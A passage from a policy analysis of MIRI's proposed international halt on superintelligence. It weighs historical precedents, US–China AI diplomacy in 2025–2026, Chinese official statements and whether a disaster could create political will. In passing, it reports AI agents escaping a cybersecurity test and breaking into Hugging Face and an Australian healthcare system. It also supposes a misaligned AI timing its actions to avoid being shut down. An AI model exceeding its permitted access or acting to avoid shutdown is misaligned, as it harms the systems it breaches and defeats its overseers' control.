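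Korzekwa's main doubt is whether any one actor would have captured most of the gains. Cleaner air benefits the public, and a vaccine maker may not earn much more by finishing two months early, so any one actor may have stood to gain closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. He expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than the value of nuclear power or geoengineering, and notes that Microsoft had already invested $10 billion in OpenAI when he wrote.

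MIRI's proposed ban on research has fewer parallels. Scher and colleagues cite the guidelines on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) that followed the Asilomar conference of 1975 and barred the most dangerous experiments. They also cite American export controls on cryptography, which the government began to relax in 1996. The guidelines left biologists free to continue the rest of their research, whereas MIRI wants to stop the main line of AI research. Cryptography is more like AI because it consists of mathematics and software, but the controls limited what Americans could send abroad and did not stop the research.

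### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing a ban by force. The record since then is less encouraging than they suggest.

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but a bombing campaign by Israel and the United States began that day and made the visit impossible. According to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (Cyprus Mail, 2026), a Reuters account of a confidential IAEA report, the twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained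 nuclear material.

The IAEA has also lost track of Iran's uranium. Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60% before the strikes, according to Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*. Weapons need about 90%, and the 2015 nuclear deal capped Iran at 3.67%. In March 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said he believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan, but his inspectors have not been able to check. In June he said inspections were "going to happen", according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026).

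By mid-November, inspectors had not visited any of the bombed sites. The Indian newspaper Metro Vaartha (2026) reports that Iran let inspectors into the Bushehr power station in September, but refuses to discuss the other sites while President Trump threatens more strikes. It also reports that attackers hit Iranian nuclear sites again in a war that began on 28 February 2026.

Iranian politicians now openly discuss leaving the NPT. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, called for a discussion of withdrawal. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported the next day that members of parliament were debating it. According to Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the foreign ministry says nobody has told it of a decision to withdraw and that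 Iran still considers itself bound by the treaty. There is no verified evidence that Iran has moved to build a bomb.

States do sometimes use force to stop a dangerous programme, and the strikes on Iran wrecked most of the plants. Nobody knows whether Iran would have built a bomb otherwise. But the strikes also left inspectors unable to see what had survived, and 440 kg of uranium is easier to move than an enrichment plant. An attack on a data centre could have the same result. The chips would be hard to replace, but the weights of a trained model are a file that its owners could already have copied elsewhere, and the researchers would still know their methods. With no inspectors on the ground, other governments would have to guess what was left.

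Members of MIRI's agreement would accept such attacks in advance, which Iran never did. The rule that a departing state must give up its large chip clusters has little precedent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveys eight agreements, including the NPT, and finds that their exit terms mainly cover states that want to leave before the goal is reached. If a powerful state refused to hand over its chips when it left, the others would have to choose between letting it leave anyway and attacking it.

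### Rivals who joined forces against a common threat

MIRI's Technical Governance Team thinks non-proliferation is an incomplete analogy for its proposal. In *The Coalition* (2025), the team compares the halt to a military alliance between rivals who face the same urgent threat. It gives seven examples, from the Greek cities that fought Persia in 481–479 BC to the coalition against the Islamic State. Russia and Japan fought on the same side in the First World War nine years after fighting each other. Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, backed the Soviet Union as soon as Hitler invaded it.

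The team argues that superintelligence is at least as serious a threat as the Nazis were, and that a threat of that size requires setting aside old grievances and makes great expense acceptable. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its annual GDP, and the team expects a halt to cost far less.

The halt would bind everyone, including superpowers, because it is meant to prevent superintelligence from being built at all, whereas non-proliferation tries to keep an existing weapon from spreading. The MIRI Technical Governance Team assumes that some governments and companies would race to build superintelligence whatever the risk, so it wants the coalition to make racing impossible and does not count on deterring them. In a separate post, the team argues that countries controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could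 do this even if others never joined.

The team concedes that critics could call the threat unclear, not truly external and perhaps impossible to defeat, but expects the danger to become clearer with time. However, Churchill's alliance with Moscow began only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Until then, Stalin had a non-aggression pact with Hitler. Governments that waited for a similar attack by a misaligned superintelligence would act too late.

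The analogy is also weak because, by the team's own dates, none of the seven coalitions lasted more than ten years, while a halt might need several decades. The team itself says that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. The threat from superintelligence would remain throughout the halt, but if the halt succeeded, later leaders would not see the threat and might come to doubt it. The seven cases are also all alliances that formed, so they cannot show how often rivals facing a common threat fail to unite.

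### Why critics think the successes do not carry over

Critics think states mostly gave up weapons and technologies they could do without. *The Tragedy of Productivity* compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight points and finds AI the hardest to restrain on every one. Armies can achieve most of what chemical and biological weapons do by conventional means. Nuclear weapons are more useful but offer little economic reward. AI promises both military and economic advantage and has no substitute. Success in AI also brings prestige rather than the disgrace attached to chemical weapons, and civilian and military AI systems use the same methods and hardware.

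Some of these ratings seem to overstate how hard AI is to control. The comparison rates AI development as unobservable because it is software, although the largest training runs need thousands of chips and as much electricity as a town. It rates the barriers to entry as low, although it puts the cost of frontier development at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also makes biological weapons look easier to police than they are by rating their facilities as observable. The Soviet Union kept a biological weapons programme secret under a convention that had no credible way to verify compliance.

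Scher accepts several of the critics' distinctions. Private companies run AI development, whereas governments own nuclear weapons. More powerful AI is both more useful and more dangerous, and fewer people recognise the danger than with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. He also contrasts the $10 billion market for CFCs with Nvidia's stock value of $4 trillion. Those figures are not comparable, because one is the size of a product market and the other is a company's valuation, but Scher's own rough guess is that the AI industry is about thirty times larger, so far more money is still at stake. He replies that a misaligned superintelligence, unlike a nuclear arsenal, would kill its owner too, though this gives leaders a reason to support a halt only if they believe it.

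Critics also point out that the nuclear powers kept their arsenals under the NPT, while states without the bomb promised not to build one. The United States and the Soviet Union later reduced their stockpiles and gave up certain tests and missiles, but neither gave up its deterrent. A halt would require more of the leading powers, because they would have to stop before building a technology that many of their advisers consider decisive.

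The United States once proposed a comparable arrangement, the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under the control of an international authority. The Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that researchers mostly take the plan's failure as a warning. It cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that a rival will not think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. China could raise the same objection to MIRI's halt, which would freeze AI development while American companies are ahead. But the review also finds that a disruptive technology can briefly make radical proposals politically possible. Just after the Second World War, influential Americans seriously considered giving up their nuclear monopoly.

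Other critics compare the halt to bans on things people will pay for. Cocaine and heroin still reach buyers, athletes use banned drugs, and luxury goods get into North Korea. When the police shut down one drug supplier, prices rise and attract new ones. This comparison fits AI chip manufacturing poorly. Scher estimates that about three factories produce all the logic dies, the parts of the chip that do the computing, and a newcomer could not quickly replace them. The comparison fits better for chips already sold, which smugglers can move, and for training methods, which researchers can pass on by word of mouth.

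### Forgotten successes and remembered failures

Both sides choose their examples, so neither list shows how often restraint works. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how often it does, because they remember the weapons that escaped control and mostly forget the technologies that nobody built. He has collected many cases of the latter, including a 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed, radiological "death dust", and OGAS, an early Soviet version of the internet. He adds that when people do remember an abandoned technology, they tend to assume it would never have worked.

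A made-up example shows how large the error could be. Suppose people tried to restrain 100 technologies and succeeded with 50. If historians recorded 90% of the failures but only 30% of the successes, their records would contain 45 failures and 15 successes. Restraint would seem to have worked a quarter of the time, when it worked half the time.

Counts of successful restraint can also be too high. If a government breaks a ban in secret and nobody finds out, the ban counts as a success. Engineers also abandoned many technologies because they cost too much, and those cases aren't evidence that people can resist building a technology they want. Maas acknowledges that motives are often hard to establish. Bureaucratic infighting or political instability ended some of the projects on his list, and treaties, public opinion or concern about risk seems to have been decisive in only a few cases.

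A better test is to count every case of one kind, whether or not restraint held. The closest we have to such a count is for nuclear weapons programmes. Maas estimates that states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 of them, and they abandoned most. Bourgon notes that in the 1950s it was reasonable to expect the weapons to keep spreading until there was a nuclear war. But this record covers only one technology, and the states that gave up their programmes did so while others kept the bomb. It is much weaker evidence about whether the leaders in a field will stop together.

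### Which cases AI resembles

MIRI's rules on chips most resemble nuclear non-proliferation. Few companies can make the chips, large data centres are hard to hide, and a new supplier would need years and a great deal of money. The ban on research, which small teams could break almost anywhere, is closer to the Biological Weapons Convention. In his 2025 talk, Scher called verifying this ban one of the plan's weak points.

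Bourgon replies that a taboo can do much to enforce a ban without a police state. He points to germline editing, which tens of thousands of people could carry out on their own but very few attempt, because their colleagues would shun them and they would lose their funding. AI researchers face the opposite incentives today, since companies and universities reward them for advancing the field. Korzekwa doubts that a taboo would take hold in a field where so many people have already invested their careers. Scientists avoided geoengineering while the field was young, but a 2006 paper by one prominent researcher, Paul Crutzen, was enough to change that. The number of papers on the topic rose more than twentyfold within two years.

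Maas finds that AI lacks, or has less of, several features that made other technologies easier to abandon. Those technologies often took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing profitable along the way, whereas AI companies can sell each new model. A single institution controlled some of the abandoned technologies, and the public disliked others.

Public attitudes could change quickly, and MIRI hopes they will. Bourgon credits *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, with helping to bring President Reagan into negotiations with Gorbachev. Korzekwa finds that opponents of nuclear power and challenge trials still cite disasters from decades ago, though he warns that public reactions are hard to predict or steer. Chernobyl was an argument for designing reactors responsibly, but much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power. An AI disaster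 might lead to demands for a halt, or to restrictions that have little to do with superintelligence.

A halt would also have to work better than any of these bans. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity has managed nuclear proliferation fairly well for eighty years, and that another eighty years without superintelligence might well be enough. But North Korea built a bomb during the past eighty years, and the world survived. Korzekwa observes that with most technologies the danger grows with the number of units, so two power plants are about twice as risky as one. He concludes that if a single AI system could endanger everyone, regulation as successful as that of nuclear power would still be inadequate.

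## What China, the United States and other governments have said and done

By late November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI accidents, and an American official said they had also agreed to a limit on military use. Neither had agreed to limit how capable its AI systems may become, which MIRI's halt would require.

A government can want to hear when a rival's AI system goes wrong, and insist that people make the decisions in war, while still racing to train larger models. Progress on accidents or weapons is therefore weak evidence that a halt is near.

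| Step | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024: people, not AI, decide on the use of nuclear weapons | A particular use | Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed it |
| May 2026: a dialogue on AI between the governments | Talks | Agreed |
| September 2026: a channel for AI-related incidents | Talks about accidents | Both governments announced it |
| November 2026: people stay involved in military decisions made with AI | A particular use | The US Treasury secretary reported it; no written text |
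| November 2026: "joint guardrails" | Unspecified | President Trump announced them; no written text |
| A halt or cap on AI development | Capabilities | Not agreed |

### The Trump-Xi meetings

When Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in South Korea in October 2025, he proposed cooperation on subjects including AI, telecom fraud and infectious diseases. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025) found the White House's response unclear. The two men have met three times since. In Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to launch the dialogue, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University. In September, after a three-day summit in Washington, they announced the incident channel and scheduled an AI dialogue for November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree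 to set up AI safety channel* notes that the Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details.

An incident channel could keep one government from mistaking a runaway AI system for an attack by the other. In July, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Secure lines between officials are also an early step in MIRI's staged plan, but governments that mean to keep competing want them too. Washington and Moscow, for example, kept building missiles after they set up their hotline in 1963.

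As the summit ended, Trump told journalists that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reports. He put the American lead over China at one to two years and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." MIRI's agreement would require him to stop and to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. His estimate of the lead is also longer than Scher and colleagues', so he may believe he would be giving up more than they think he would.

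The two governments also gave different accounts of the September summit. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the U.S. formulation", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Trump uses the term for AI in general, including today's chatbots, so an American promise about "super intelligence" would not necessarily be about the smarter-than-human systems MIRI wants to prevent. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to adopt the term and gave regulators 60 days to define it. A treaty would need a far more exact definition that both countries accept.

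Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times based on the Xinhua news agency. China's account also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI but did not mention AI chips, although the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls three days earlier. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that the White House had not yet published its own account.

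In Shenzhen, Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology and would not let anyone "control or stifle" it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit*. In the same speech he called it "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management. The next day he said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

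The remarks are consistent if Trump has in mind a few rules between two countries about how they use AI. Such rules would not limit training, and they might never be written down. The Diplomat observed in 2025 that several informal deals between Washington and Beijing had already collapsed that year because the two sides disagreed about what the terms were.

### How Chinese officials describe the danger

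On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that after an "intelligence explosion", usually understood as AI improving itself faster and faster, AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026).

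The article makes it harder to claim that only Americans fear extinction. But it does not call for slower development, and some may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. The key phrase is also ambiguous, since some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence that would not require AI to improve itself.

Xi's remark about human control, three days later, is weak evidence of how much weight the article carries, because the phrase was already in use. Zhong Yan (2026), in a July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website about the Hugging Face break-in, also wanted AI to stay under human control at all times. Zhong treats loss of control as a real risk and cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that it happens. But he says that refusing to develop AI is the wrong response, and that countries should govern it faster as they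 develop it. He blames the break-in on America's light regulation and criticises the European Union for rules so strict that they hold back innovation.

Other senior figures worry about different dangers. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could threaten the Party's grip on power, according to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026). In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing fears rogue AI less than it fears people using AI to tear society apart.

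Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank with ties to Chinese intelligence, published an essay on threats to national security ten days after the *Qiushi* warning. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), the AI dangers he described were deepfakes, manipulation of what people think, and biased algorithms. He wants faster AI legislation and a national network that uses AI to spot threats in real time. A government with these concerns might regulate AI strictly at home without wanting to stop developing it.

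China's official policy is still to speed up AI development. Yu Xiaohui (2026), who runs a state research academy for information technology, wrote in *Qiushi* in May that Xi regards this as a strategic question for the country. Gao Wen, a member of the national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that fear of losing control is no reason to slow it. He would restrict only systems that can exceed their design limits or change their own goals, according to the Russian news site Sia.ru, which relies on a South China Morning Post report.

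Chinese companies have ambitions that MIRI's research restrictions would probably forbid. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies now take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. That would help explain why they discuss self-improvement so openly.

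China's proposals for international governance are mostly about access to AI. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. In July 2026 Xi offered to help developing countries build AI capabilities and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". At a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi, he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Poorer countries have good reasons to welcome these proposals, but each stronger open model would be another that a later halt would have to control.

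The Party's newspapers also print the opposite view. In January People's Daily asked Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, why superintelligence had become a worldwide concern, and he argued for putting safety first. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried the interview in English under the headline "Better slow than sorry". The interview does not commit the government to anything, but it shows that a Chinese scientist can argue for caution in the official press.

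### The American accord and the proposed ban

On the day of Trump's order on terminology, the White House also obtained a voluntary safety agreement from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) calls it the Frontier Responsibility Joint Commitment, but most American reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It does not limit what the companies can build, but auditors with real access could help with a later halt, because governments would have people who know what the laboratories are doing.

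A few members of Congress want much more. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill in September to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for anyone working on it. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence before 2027. She was responding to an essay by Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who warned that people might lose control of systems far more capable than themselves. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes both Ansari and Wang.

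Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November, which makes a hearing for such a bill more likely. The bill would still be unlikely to become law while Trump is president, because Congress would need two thirds of each chamber to override his veto. Two thirds of the Senate would also have to approve a treaty. A president could make an agreement with China without the Senate, but a successor could abandon it just as easily.

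### Countries that supply the chips, and the rest

Other governments have said much less about a halt. The closest thing to a shared position on the danger is the Bletchley Declaration, issued at a summit in Britain in November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories included China, the United States, Britain, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, as well as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies supply chips or the machines that make them. Russia and Taiwan did not sign. The declaration calls for research and cooperation on risk, but not for a halt.

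The European Union has gone further in law than the others. Under its AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" unless the developer can show otherwise, and the developer must notify regulators, test the model and reduce the risks. The EU therefore already has officials who deal with training compute, but it uses its threshold to decide which developers must take precautions, while MIRI would prohibit training above a threshold one-tenth as high.

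Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin had planned a three-way meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, but there is no record of a Russian commitment on AI from it. India hosted the summit at which Xi made his open-source proposal. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are building large data centres with American chips, so they have money at stake in continued growth, but they also need export licences from Washington.

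That dependence matters more to a halt than anything these governments have declared. The American rules of 16 November are meant to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips remotely through data centres in third countries. If the United States can set conditions on a data centre it does not own or host, it could set different ones to enforce a halt. Taiwan and the Netherlands would be under similar pressure if both the United States and China wanted a halt. Otherwise, a smaller country can do little, since a Dutch or Taiwanese refusal to supply chips would hurt that country's own industry and could bring retaliation.

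### Would China refuse, or sign and cheat?

Critics who say China would refuse a halt can quote Chinese officials. Xi treats faster AI development as strategically important, and state media reject slowing down even when they accept that people could lose control of AI. In November, a New York Times opinion article predicted that China would panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* compared that prediction to a work of fiction and praised China's fast, steady progress.

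These statements are a poor guide to how Beijing would answer an offer of a joint halt, though. They reject slowing down while the United States carries on, and neither government's account of the 2026 meetings suggests that Washington has proposed stopping together. Gao's exception for systems that change their own goals also gives negotiators some common ground, since that is part of what MIRI fears. But Gao would restrict only the dangerous systems, and Scher and colleagues think nobody can reliably identify those before training them.

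American chip policy gives Beijing grounds for suspicion. MIRI's agreement would reward countries that join with access to chips, whereas Washington currently restricts chips to keep China behind. Fu accuses unnamed countries of using their technological lead to contain rivals, and he wants China to depend less on foreign technology. If China succeeds in making its own advanced chips, it will have less reason to sign the agreement to get American ones, or to comply for fear of losing them.

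China's leaders might sign the agreement and secretly run a national project, which would take only a few hundred people and some hidden chips if methods had improved enough. Even if the leaders meant to keep the agreement, companies and local officials might evade it. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors, until the central government sent its own inspection teams. A provincial government that is proud of its AI company would have similar reasons to hide a training run.

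The joint inspectors MIRI proposes, half of them American, would not answer to provincial officials. International inspectors already visit civilian nuclear sites in China, working with Chinese agencies inside Party-led ministries, so the idea has some precedent there. Beijing can also stop a company quickly, as in 2020, when regulators blocked the payments firm Ant Group's share sale at the last minute. That power would help against companies that cheat, but not if the leadership itself were cheating.

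China would also have reason to doubt the United States, which left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, both times after a change of president. The United States withdrew openly rather than violating the agreements in secret, but a Chinese negotiator who expected the next president to leave a halt would want China to be able to resume development.

### Is the United States the larger obstacle?

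Some people who study AI treaties think the main obstacle to a halt is the United States, not China as critics claim. The United States has the leading companies and the most advanced chips, and its president rejects both a slowdown and international regulation. Xi asked for talks on AI before Trump agreed to them, and continues to ask for more. These people see "China would never agree" mainly as an excuse for American companies that do not want to stop.

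Xi's record is less favourable to a halt than this suggests. The governance he proposes would spread AI and give China more say over the rules, which suits a country that is behind in AI. His government has not restrained Zhipu or Tencent, or said publicly that it would stop if the United States did, though either step could have shown that it was willing to accept limits. Smith calls in his subtitle for making China "properly scared", which implies he does not think Beijing is frightened enough yet.

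On the public record, the United States is still the more immediate obstacle to a halt. Trump has ruled out the kind of agreement MIRI proposes, while China has neither accepted nor rejected one. A new president or a serious accident could change the American position, and China would then have to answer. Nobody can tell from its present statements what it would say, but the large number of Chinese officials who put development first suggests that American willingness would not be enough.

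### What would count against MIRI's reply

MIRI responds to these refusals by saying that leaders do not yet understand the danger, and some evidence supports this. Trump calls the technology "almost completely good", and Fu's essay on threats to China is about deepfakes and algorithms. Ansari and Sanders, who take warnings of extinction seriously, responded to them by calling for a ban.

But the reply cannot be tested if every refusal counts as proof that a leader has failed to understand. There has to be some sign of understanding other than agreeing to a halt, such as telling advisers that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, or closing the riskiest state projects at home. If a leader who had done either then turned down an offer of a mutual halt with credible inspections in order to win the race, that would be strong evidence against MIRI. A refusal would be much weaker evidence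 if the offer lacked credible inspections, since even a frightened government may keep racing if it expects its rival to cheat.

No government has yet been in that position. The *Qiushi* article is the closest example, because it says human survival may be at stake but does not call for a slowdown. This is not conclusive, since a writer who thought extinction very unlikely could publish the same warning.

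Evidence from the AI companies is more troubling for MIRI. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10% and admits that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Yet Smith quotes him defending Anthropic as doing its best. People like him understand the danger and have not stopped. MIRI could answer that they believe their rivals would carry on, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coordinated slowdown. Heads of state have ways to restrain rivals that company researchers lack, so their choices would be a better test of whether understanding the danger leads people to stop.

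MIRI also expects a crisis or near miss to produce political will quickly. The Hugging Face break-in was a small test of this. Within about ten weeks, the two governments had set up an incident channel and the White House had reached its accord with the companies, but Trump was still refusing to slow down and China was still speeding up. Nobody died in the break-in, so MIRI can reasonably say it was too mild. If an AI system that had escaped its developers' control killed thousands of people, and both governments accepted that this was the cause, MIRI's view implies they would at least open talks on limiting capabilities. If a year later they had only improved the incident channel and put more money into their own AI programmes, lack of understanding would no longer be a convincing explanation for the absence of talks.

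## Interviews with negotiators, wargames and opinion polls

Arms control negotiators interviewed by Jeremie and Edouard Harris in autumn 2026 did not expect the United States and China to sign an AI treaty. The brothers, whose company Gladstone AI assessed catastrophic AI risk for the US government in 2024, reported the interviews in a post titled *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*. Jeremie Harris told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it, and that the United States does not yet have the technology to verify that China had stopped.

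Harris, who is known as a China hawk, had not set out to dismiss a treaty with China. In July, according to NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, he said it was starting to feel as if one would have to be "on the table". How much weight the negotiators' shared view deserves depends on how many of them the brothers asked, how they chose them, and whether they asked about a formal treaty or about any limit at all. The last point matters for MIRI because its proposed agreement would not have to go to the Senate.

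The Senate is an obstacle. Semafor found senators split even over opening a channel to talk to China about AI. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to one but wanted to see the details, while others thought a dialogue could backfire. The split did not follow party lines, so the Democrats' win in November may not change much. Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reported in September that top administration officials doubted any AI agreement could be credibly enforced or verified, and that Trump's team was divided over whether to negotiate.

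Negotiators would probably be pessimistic about any treaty this year. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that the old treaty-based approach is unlikely to work among three nuclear "peers". The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026) notes that China has repeatedly refused to join a nuclear agreement with the United States and Russia. The negotiators' forecast is therefore a fair guide to the next few years, but a weaker guide to what governments would do if relations changed greatly. Perry World House is more hopeful about small agreements on AI and nuclear weapons, where governments have already made modest progress without treaties.

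### Officials who have negotiated with China on AI

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI risk. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese side dismissed runaway AI as an academic concern and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the newspaper that China sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

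Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, gives a similar account in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). He thinks more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously and that China's leaders speak about them a little more openly. But China also has several capable models, and Center suspects that Beijing may see American worries as a chance to sell them abroad while the United States hesitates. Sullivan and Center both worked for the American side, and a Chinese delegate might say that Washington was asking for cooperation on safety while cutting off China's supply of chips.

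Sebastian Mallaby, a writer who visited four Chinese cities in 2026, told The Wire China that academics and technology companies raised AI safety with him before he mentioned it. This surprised him because friends who had worked on the Biden administration's chip controls had led him to expect little interest. But he was meeting the audience for his book, who may care more about AI safety than the officials who would negotiate a halt.

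Some American opponents of arms control think China is eager for an AI agreement. An article from the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, argues that Beijing would cheat while American law forced American companies to comply. This view is hard to reconcile with the 2024 Geneva talks, where the Chinese delegates changed the subject as soon as the Americans raised the danger. China's motives could have changed since then, but critics cannot use both accounts at once, because a government that regards limits as a trap will refuse to sign the agreement that a government planning to cheat would be eager to sign.

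Expert judgements of this kind can go out of date within days. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI policy centre in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on governing AI. Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue at their Beijing summit that same week, although Mehta may have been right about the policymakers.

### Whether a disaster would create the will

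The Harris brothers expect something like this on a larger scale. Jeremie Harris described to Shapira a scenario in which a rogue AI incident cuts power to 93 million people for a month and kills two million. Trump would then negotiate a deal directly with Xi. The brothers want the United States to develop ways of enforcing such a deal beforehand. But they have in mind a slowdown, which might fall well short of MIRI's halt even if their prediction is right.

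A deal between the two leaders would bypass the Senate, but the United States still could not check that China had stopped. Fear could partly make up for the lack of verification, since in the two-state game described earlier a more frightened state needed less assurance that its rival would halt. But a blackout that killed two million people would not necessarily persuade anyone that superintelligence would kill everybody, and leaders might conclude instead that they needed better-protected power grids.

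The best historical support comes from the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. According to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, American and Soviet nuclear negotiations had produced nothing substantive before the crisis. That slightly overstates the case, since both countries had signed the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in Antarctica. Nine months after the crisis, the two countries agreed on a hotline and the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The US Senate approved the test ban 80 to 19, so a bad enough scare can overcome the obstacle that Harris considers decisive.

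The contents of those agreements are less encouraging for MIRI. The test ban covered explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two governments could not agree on inspections, and they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. If an AI disaster led to agreements in the same way, the first might cover large data centres that satellites can see but leave out research, and governments might need another ten years to agree on the rest.

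The Council on Foreign Relations article cites China's absence from the missile crisis as one reason for scepticism about arms control. An AI disaster inside China would presumably make more of an impression there than one in America.

The two governments would also have to agree on what had happened. In September 2026 Australia disclosed that OpenAI's agents had broken into its healthcare system in June and nearly reached private medical records. According to Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026), OpenAI did not discover the breach until August. If the victim had been China, its government could have spent two months blaming the United States before OpenAI itself knew about the breach. Xiao Qian, an academic at Tsinghua University, told Channel 4 News that people would not know whether they were seeing a faulty model or "some deliberate action". A deadly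 incident could therefore push the two countries toward war rather than a deal.

Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, says in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post that people can wait for an AI Chernobyl or put guardrails in place before one happens. He hopes they will act early, and says that *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, inspired a new documentary meant to encourage this. The earlier film suggests that leaders can be frightened without a new disaster, but it aired in November 1983, and Reagan and Gorbachev did not sign their first treaty to cut missiles until December 1987.

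Anyone who relies on a disaster needs one that kills enough people to frighten both leaders but leaves them able to prevent the next one. There is no particular reason to expect a misaligned AI to provide such a warning, especially if it is capable enough to see that a failed attempt would get it shut down.

### What a wargame can test

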